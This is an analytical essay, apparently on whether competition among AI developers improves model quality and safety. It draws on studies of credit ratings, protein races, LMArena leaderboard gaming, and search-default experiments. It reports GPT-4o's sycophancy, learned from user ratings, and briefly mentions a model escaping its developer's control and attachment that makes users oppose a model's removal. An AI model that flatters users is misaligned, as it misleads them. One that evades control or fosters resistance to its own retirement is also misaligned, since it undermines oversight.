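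*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the credit rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, and Standard & Poor's became worse at predicting which companies would default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade", compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

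Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have made a good reputation less valuable to credit rating agencies. An agency has a reason to be strict if it expects large future profits that depend on investors' trust. When a new rival cuts into those profits, the agency has less to lose if investors later find that its ratings were too generous. Investors, including pension funds whose rules require them to rely on ratings, bear the losses.

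Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding. They also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but found no link with the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such differences, for instance by showing that Fitch did not grow faster in more profitable industries. The emissions study is stronger evidence, because it includes stations that have neighbours but do not compete for customers.

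### Races to publish first

AI developers also compete to be early, as scientists do. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. A team that takes longer can produce a more accurate structure, but it risks being second.

Suppose the first team gets full credit, the second gets half, and a team thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being first. On average it would get 80 percent of the full credit. Another month would make the work 5 percent better but reduce the chance of being first to 50 percent, and the expected share of the credit to 75 percent. Since 1.05 × 0.75 is less than 0.8, the team does better by publishing now. If coming second earned 80 percent of the credit, it would do better to wait.

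Most teams have to submit their structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that calculates or checks several measures of quality, so teams can't inflate their scores. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone started work on it, using facts such as the number of earlier papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th.

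Teams were 60 percent more likely to race over the more important proteins. They finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

Important proteins may also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive. These groups had less reason to race because they published about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. The link between importance and low quality was weaker in these groups. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who thought a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

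Later teams usually repaired the damage by repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost to those teams and their funders at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Racing lowered this quality even though specialists could look up much of it, because so much of the credit depended on being first. Quality that people can check seems to improve only when someone rewards it.

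In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) applied Hill and Stein's approach to open AI models on Hugging Face, where people adapt published models and release their own versions. They followed 66,935 adapted versions of 805 base models released in 2024, using "likes" as a proxy for quality. They estimated that versions released a month later received about 3 percent fewer likes, and that versions released in a week with twice as many versions of the same base model received 4 to 5 percent fewer.

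Liu and colleagues interpret this as consistent with a race to the bottom, but they acknowledge that they did not test the models' performance or safety. Late versions may get fewer likes because people have moved on to something newer. The study therefore shows that releasing early brings slightly more attention, but not whether developers did worse work to get it.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Attention matters to the largest developers too. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on standard tests. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that on 1 December, Altman told OpenAI's staff that they were in a "code red" and had to put more resources into ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and was still well ahead, but Gemini had grown to 650 million monthly users. OpenAI was also spending heavily and counting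 on raising another $100 billion.

Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. OpenAI started daily calls about the work and temporarily moved staff between teams. Ten days after the memo, it released a new model, GPT-5.2.

OpenAI made room for this by putting off its advertising plans, its Pulse personal assistant, and agents meant to help users with shopping and health (PPC Land). Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks (Low, 2025). Some of the delays were expensive because OpenAI had been relying on advertising and other postponed projects to help it break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025).

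This is roughly what the optimists expect from competition. Google improved its product, and OpenAI gave up some revenue for a while to improve its own. However, all four of Altman's reported priorities were things that users notice within days. The reports include no mention of OpenAI taking staff or computing power away from safety work, or of it doing extra safety work.

### Flattery that users rewarded

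Altman's memo also mentioned "user signals", according to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's notes on a Wall Street Journal article. ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day which of two answers was better. OpenAI used the users' choices to train GPT-4o, which became very popular. But early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning.

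OpenAI had already learned how badly such signals can mislead when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that it praised users for terrible ideas. Within days, Altman announced that OpenAI had withdrawn the update for free users and would soon do the same for paying ones. Fortune reported that the flattery also broke OpenAI's own rules for the model, which said it should not flatter people or agree with them all the time.

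OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In training, OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave to answers. Suppose 70 percent of people approve of an honest opinion of their business plan and 80 percent approve of a flattering one. Training on these ratings will favour flattery, and users whose businesses fail a year later won't go back to change their ratings.

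Some expert testers said before release that the model "felt slightly off", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it.

A company competing for users has a reason to give them answers they approve of. In this case, the flattery was so extreme that people mocked examples of it online, which gave OpenAI an equally good reason to stop. Milder flattery would probably have lasted much longer, because each user sees only their own conversations and may not know that the model praises everybody. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better target but takes longer to measure.

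### Rankings by vote

Users' preferences also determine one of the best-known public rankings of AI models. LMArena, which began in 2023 as a project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, lets visitors ask any question and shows them answers from two unnamed models. They vote for the better answer and then learn which models wrote them. LMArena calculates scores from the votes so that

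chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads its rival by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their head-to-head votes, and one that leads by 20 points should win about 53 percent.

Hiding the models' names prevents visitors from voting for a famous brand, and developers can't easily train a model on the answers in advance because visitors choose the questions. But visitors usually vote quickly. They can see at once whether an answer is long, neatly formatted and friendly, while checking whether it is correct may take an hour. Developers can therefore raise a model's score by making its answers more pleasant to read.

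In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena. The different version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

Later that month, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues published a critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models appear in the ranking. They found that a few large developers had tested many versions privately and published only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4.

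Testing many versions can raise the published score even if the versions are all equally good. If scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

The critique also found that large developers received far more of the voting data. By its estimate, Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30 percent. Developers can use this data to see what visitors ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, adding it to a model's training raised the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on an automated test designed to resemble the ranking.

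LMArena replied that the critique contained factual errors. It said that any developer could test models privately and that it published scores only for released models. It also objected that the experiment used an automated judge instead of human voters.

The reply addresses luck better than it addresses tuning. Once a model is public, new votes should gradually lower a lucky score, but they won't lower the score of a model tuned to please voters, because the new voters will probably like it for the same reasons.

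After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena tightened its rules for developers and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves. Later in 2025, it began adjusting its standard ranking for length and formatting. This reduces the reward for a polished appearance, but flattery and false confidence are harder to adjust for.

### Faults that customers noticed

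Users judge quality much better when they quickly find out whether an answer works. In August 2025, many programmers complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic investigated and, in a September post-mortem, traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models.

The first fault sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third could remove the most likely next word from a model's options.

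Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the complaints harder to investigate. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to save computing power. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand. Customers had no way to check, because a bug and a deliberate cut can produce the same bad answers.

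A programmer whose code won't run knows it within minutes and can try another company's model the same afternoon. Anthropic therefore had a strong commercial reason to find and explain the faults. Someone who asked Anthropic's model about a contract might have received a slightly worse answer without ever noticing.

### Which kinds of AI safety buyers can observe

Safety problems also differ in how soon a buyer can notice them and in whom they hurt:

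| Problem | When a buyer could notice | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a court case | Within minutes, if the buyer checks | The buyer |
| It writes software with a hidden security flaw | After an attack, or never | The buyer and the software's users |
| It gives flattering but bad advice | Months later, or never | The buyer and sometimes other people |
| It helps a customer attack a hospital's computers | Immediately, but this buyer wants the help | The hospital and its patients |
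| It escapes its developer's control during a test | Only if the developer or a victim reports it | Possibly anyone |

Competition will probably reduce the first problem, but developers could easily neglect the second and third for the same reason the kettle company neglected its switch. The fourth resembles the emissions tests, because some customers will prefer the less careful supplier. The last usually happens before there is a product to buy, so customers have little chance to influence it.

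Better measurement could lead competition to reduce problems that customers rarely check for, such as hidden flaws in software and flattery. An independent organisation could run the same tests for these problems on every major model and publish the results. Developers could also report how many days and what access they gave their testers. But rankings by vote show that developers will tune their models for any measure that affects sales, so the organisation would need to keep some of its questions secret and change them often.

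If developers can choose and pay the outside auditors they have agreed to hire, those auditors may compete for their business by being lenient, as the emissions stations did.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to avoid this. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

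The factories in that group also reduced their pollution. The audit reports went to a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding the limit, so customers played no part in the reduction.

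## Do several providers show customers what they prefer, or only what they were given?

Where no regulator steps in, developers respond mainly to what people buy and use. That serves customers well only if their behaviour reflects what they want. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may like it best, but they may also be used to it, have never tried anything else, or not want to lose their past conversations. The company can't tell from its sales figures which of these reasons applies.

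### What customers get without choosing it

AI customers encounter defaults at three levels. A provider's assistant can come with another product they bought, as Gemini does with many Android phones and Copilot does with Microsoft's office software. Inside an app, the developer preselects a model, which users get unless they choose another from the menu. Training also gives each model a default style, including how long its answers are, how warm it sounds and how readily it disagrees.

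Installing another company's app takes a minute. Switching models within an app is just as quick if the developer offers a choice, but users can't return to a model the developer has withdrawn. They can ask for blunter answers, but they have no list of styles to choose from, and many may not realise that a company chose the style they have.

One decision can also change all three. Someone who switches from Copilot to ChatGPT for its speed also gets a different preselected model and a different manner, so the switch doesn't show that they wanted ChatGPT's manner.

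### When a choice reveals a preference

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, which they call revealed preference. The inference works when the customer

- knows about the alternatives,
- has tried them,
- can leave cheaply, and
- has alternatives that differ in ways they care about.

Market share can be misleading when some of these conditions fail. Suppose 100 people use assistant A because it came with their phones. The phone company then makes them all choose between A and a rival, B, and 4 switch to B. A's 96% share makes it look as if 96 people prefer it.

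Suppose instead that the company pays all 100 to use B for two weeks before they choose, and 30 keep it. Without the trial, 26 of those 30 would have stayed with A because they didn't know they would like B.

Finally, suppose the company switches everyone to B and never asks. Two months later, 45 still use it, including the 30 who like it and another 15 who prefer A but haven't switched back. A's share could therefore be 96, 70 or 55 percent with the same people and the same two products. The 70 percent is the best measure of preference because, in that case, people chose after trying both.

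### An experiment with search engines

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran much the same test with Google and Microsoft's Bing. They recruited Americans who searched the web on desktop or laptop computers and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The main analysis covers 1,461 people, 96 percent of whom mostly used Google beforehand.

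The researchers assigned the Google users at random to one of four groups:

- The control group only read instructions about bookmarks.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then set it.
- The paid trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then made the same active choice.
- The changed default group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody asked them to choose again afterwards.

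These were Bing's shares of the groups' searches, including the searches of people who turned the money down:

| Group | While the payment lasted | At the end of the two-month study |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | about 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | 60% | 22% |
| Changed default | 73% | about 40% |

Having to choose made almost no difference, but many of Google's users had never given Bing a proper try, so their choices may not show which they would prefer after using both. Of those paid $10 to switch, a third kept Bing when they could later choose freely. Their ratings of Bing's overall quality also rose, closing about a third of the gap with Google. In an exit survey of people who had kept Bing after the trial, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected.

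Changing the default had the largest lasting effect, even though the payment covered only two days. When asked why they were still using Bing, 38 percent of this group said they wanted to, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. A default can therefore keep people on a product they would rather leave, but it can also introduce them to one they come to like.

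The few people who had started with Bing behaved differently. When they had to choose, Google's share of their searches rose from about 4 to 18 percent. Most of them used Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default, and some had apparently kept using Bing even though they preferred Google. Paying them to try Google led no more of them to switch than asking them to choose did, probably because they already knew what Google was like.

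People also differed widely in how much they cared which search engine they used. An offer of $1 moved 31 percent of searches to Bing, but at $25 about a quarter still went to Google.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate what would happen in the American desktop market if everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort. Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent, but Google would still have three quarters of the market. Google's current share therefore exaggerates how many people prefer it, though most people do.

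In a further test, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page of Bing for some people on the paid trial, without telling them. They gave Bing lower ratings, but its share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. That drop was not statistically significant, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. If users hardly react to a drop in quality, competition gives companies less reason to improve their products.

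### What carries over to AI assistants

ChatGPT became popular without being a default, since people had to go to a website and sign up. By contrast, over half of the Google users in the experiment gave their browser's default as a reason for using Google. AI users have also tried more alternatives. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and found that four in five had tried more than one.

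Some people may still know as little about the smaller assistants as Google's users knew about Bing. About 79 percent of Zou's sample had heard of Claude, but only 34 percent had used it in the past month. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76 percent of its users.

That gap could arise because using Claude made people trust it, as trying Bing improved people's opinion of Bing, or because people who already trusted Claude were more likely to start using it. Zou acknowledges that a survey can't separate the two explanations. The search experiment could, because it offered a paid trial to randomly chosen participants.

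Switching providers may be harder with AI assistants than with search engines. A search engine needs to know very little about its user, while an assistant can build up conversations, files and saved preferences that don't move easily to a rival. Allcott and colleagues found that switching costs were negligible for search, but I wouldn't assume the same for someone whose assistant has two years of notes about their business. The study also left out phones and probably most work computers, where defaults may be harder to change.

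### People who use several assistants

People who use several assistants reveal more about their preferences because they know the alternatives and can easily switch between them. About 43 percent of the people in Zou's survey had different main assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant overall for 58 percent, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent. Claude's overall share barely reflects its popularity for coding, where it was the main choice of 33 percent, close to ChatGPT's 39 percent.

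People familiar with two assistants can also rank them in a different order from their market shares. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59 percent put Claude higher. But this group isn't typical, because people content with ChatGPT had less reason to look for anything else.

People who use several AI assistants can still rely mainly on one. PYMNTS's *The Battle for AI Isn’t About Models. It’s About Habits* compares them to shoppers who buy most things from Amazon and a few from specialist shops. In its data, ChatGPT is the main tool for every kind of user, and people use other models for particular tasks.

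### Subscribers who leave

Most subscribers to AI assistants leave within a year. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied the card payments of 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. They found that 2.9 percent were paying for an assistant from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Between 20 and 45 percent of subscribers, depending on the company, were still paying a year later.

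Among AI providers, OpenAI kept the largest share of its subscribers after a year, about 45 percent, whereas Netflix and Spotify each keep nearly 70 percent, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). The same article puts the price elasticity of demand at about −4.6, so a 1 percent price increase would lose roughly 4.6 percent of subscribers. Habit and stored conversations evidently don't hold most of these people for long. Some who remain may have forgotten to cancel, since subscriptions renew automatically.

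Data from the bank PNC give a somewhat different impression. CBS News reports that subscriptions last seven months on average and are "getting stickier". With that average, most subscribers could still be leaving within a year.

Egan and colleagues also found that more people switch providers around major model releases. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the proportion of users who switched from other providers or renewed rose by about 25 percent that month. These customers seem to respond more than the search users did to quality, or at least to the publicity around a launch.

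App downloads suggest less switching. A study of seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, described by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that big launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from each other. Both findings could be true, because a free app costs nothing to keep, while a second subscription costs about $20 a month. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services is common but has become less common as individual services have become more capable.

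But only 3 percent of consumers subscribe. Subscribers tend to be younger and richer than average, and they have already thought about whether an assistant is worth the money. The other consumers include everybody who uses whatever assistant came free with a phone or an email account, and card payments provide no evidence of their preferences.

### Assistants that employers choose

At work, the customer and the user are often different people. In Zou's survey, only 28 percent of paid Copilot plans were personal, compared with 79 percent of paid ChatGPT plans. Employers or schools provided the rest.

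*The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* (Webster, 2026) reports on a survey of American consumers. Among those whose employer gave them an AI tool, 78 percent also used it for personal tasks. Copilot leads among employees who can't choose their tool at work, but the order is completely different among those who can. This looks a lot like what happened when Bing users were asked to choose and switched to Google. Employees who can choose their tools may do different work from those who can't, so the comparison is loose.

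It is less clear whether employers themselves are free to choose. Ramp's card data showed that many businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company with two suppliers can move work between them quickly. Charles River Associates' *Contested Ground* also finds that the economics of generative AI differ meaningfully from those of earlier internet markets, where a few early leaders stayed dominant for a long time.

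But Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* warns that switching costs grow as businesses build workflows and agents around one model. A firm that has spent months writing instructions that work well with Claude would have to test them all again with GPT. If it stays with Claude, it may only be because a slightly better model isn't worth the trouble of switching.

### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

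In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. When it retired GPT-4o in early 2026, users protested again under the slogan "keep4o".

Users complained about many different things. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, one person had cried all morning over losing a model that felt like a friend, and another thought GPT-5 was worse at reasoning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes people whose work had suffered because the model disappeared without notice, and others who objected mainly to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

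Competition between providers didn't give these people what they wanted, because only OpenAI could supply GPT-4o. They could move to Claude or Gemini, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that alternatives and migration were among the themes of the protest. But someone attached to a particular model has only one possible supplier, even when many companies sell assistants.

The protest is good evidence that some users cared a great deal, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many, because contented users had no reason to post. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but most users had the free version and couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Even users with access had to select GPT-4o themselves because it was no longer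 the default, so the figure probably understates how many would have been happy to keep it.

It is also unclear what the users had noticed. Many said that GPT-5 was cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of OpenAI's models and concluded that empathy had not changed. Users may have been reacting to something the tests didn't capture, or to losing a familiar companion. At the time of the first protest, they had also had months to get used to GPT-4o but only hours or days with GPT-5. Some of the people who came to prefer Bing might also have disliked it on their first day.

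### Are the models too alike for the choice to matter?

If every assistant gives much the same answers, customers' choices between them reveal little about which answers they prefer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers, even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, it reports that the models' answers fell into just two clusters. If the paper is right, five providers may offer customers much less variety than their number suggests.

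Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* When they analysed the metaphors in other ways, the answers did not fall into two groups. The original study had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two independently written pancake recipes will always look alike next to a poem about the sea. Much of the measured similarity came from this comparison, though some remained under a stricter one. They also found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

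People's behaviour also suggests that they notice differences between models. Programmers favour Claude much more than other users do, and thousands of people protested over GPT-4o. Neither would have happened if people thought all the models were the same. Reputation might explain some of the programmers' preference, but they find out quickly whether code works.

Competition might also encourage variety. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, points out that people who use AI to make things for sale have a reason to be original, because they compete for attention. That argument is about the models' users, and the companies that make the models may be pushed toward similarity if they all tune them on similar ratings from similar users.

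Models can also differ in style but be equally useful. Egan and colleagues find that consumers have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI in general, and that they increasingly treat the services as substitutes. Customers may then stay with a provider because of other features. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that integration is one such feature, and describes how Google has connected Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Someone who stays with Gemini for that reason has shown a preference for convenience, but perhaps no preference about how an assistant should answer.

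### Preferences people don't know they could act on

Customers may also care about differences they can't see, and they can't leave a provider over a practice they don't know about. More than 80 percent of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about what happens to their conversations, but about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant's developer used those conversations for training.

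Zou therefore described pairs of invented plans and asked people which they would take. The plans differed in price, in whether staff could read conversations, in whether the developer trained on them and in whether answers included sponsored content. To put a feature in dollars, Zou divided its effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar change in price:

| Feature | Value per month |
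|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

The order of these amounts is more useful than the amounts themselves, which are probably too high, since nobody had to pay them and only 18 percent of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. A developer that looked only at its sales might conclude that customers don't mind staff reading their conversations, when many have never had an easy way to refuse.

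### Does using a product create the preference?

Even people who have tried every assistant may prefer one because they have used it most. In the search experiment, 57 percent of the people who explained why they had kept Bing after the two-week trial said they had got used to it. Two years with ChatGPT might have a much stronger effect, in which case its popularity would partly reflect how early it was released.

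The people who started with Bing offer some evidence that two weeks of use isn't enough to create a preference. After the trial, Google had 16 percent of the searches of those who were paid to use it, compared with 18 percent in the group that only had to choose. Learning explains this better than habit does, because these people already knew Google. But each group had only about 30 people, so a modest effect of habit could easily have gone unnoticed.

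A preference that comes from practice can also be reasonable, because someone who has learned how to get good work out of Claude is better off using Claude. Allcott and colleagues found that their predictions of market shares were almost the same whether they treated the change as learning or as habit.

This question matters more when a product has been trained on its users' approval. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, and one update made it notoriously flattering. People who missed its warmth were perhaps missing something OpenAI had tuned to make them come back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. I think the preference is still real, but a developer can't treat it as independent evidence that the model was good for people.

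### Choice screens, portable histories and blind trials

A choice screen makes people pick a provider when they set up a device. Allcott and colleagues estimate that one on Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most people would pick the name they knew. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share to about 50 percent, but it would leave many people using a search engine they liked less, at an estimated cost of $73 per user per year.

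Their most promising option combines the two. Everyone starts with Bing and sees a choice screen two weeks later. Google's share would fall by about 15 percentage points, and users would be no worse off on average. They admit this would be hard to put into practice. For AI, a phone could come with a less familiar assistant and ask users to choose one after two weeks, although people who already had a favourite would find that annoying.

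A choice screen also does nothing for someone who would lose two years of conversations by leaving. Portable histories would let them take those conversations along. To find out how much this matters, a developer could offer a one-click transfer to a random half of its users. If 3 percent of the others left in the next six months and 10 percent of those with the offer did, about 7 percent had been staying because of their history. (The offer might also remind some people that they could leave, so a fair test would tell both halves about the alternatives.)

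Blind trials would remove the influence of the brand. LMArena's visitors already compare unnamed models, but they usually judge a single answer in a few seconds. A longer trial could give people two unnamed assistants to use for their ordinary work for a month, then ask which they would keep. If 50 percent chose ChatGPT without seeing its name and 65 percent of a similar group chose it with the name visible, the brand would account for the difference. Some participants would still recognise ChatGPT by its manner, and those who didn't would be unable to judge whether they trusted the company with their data.
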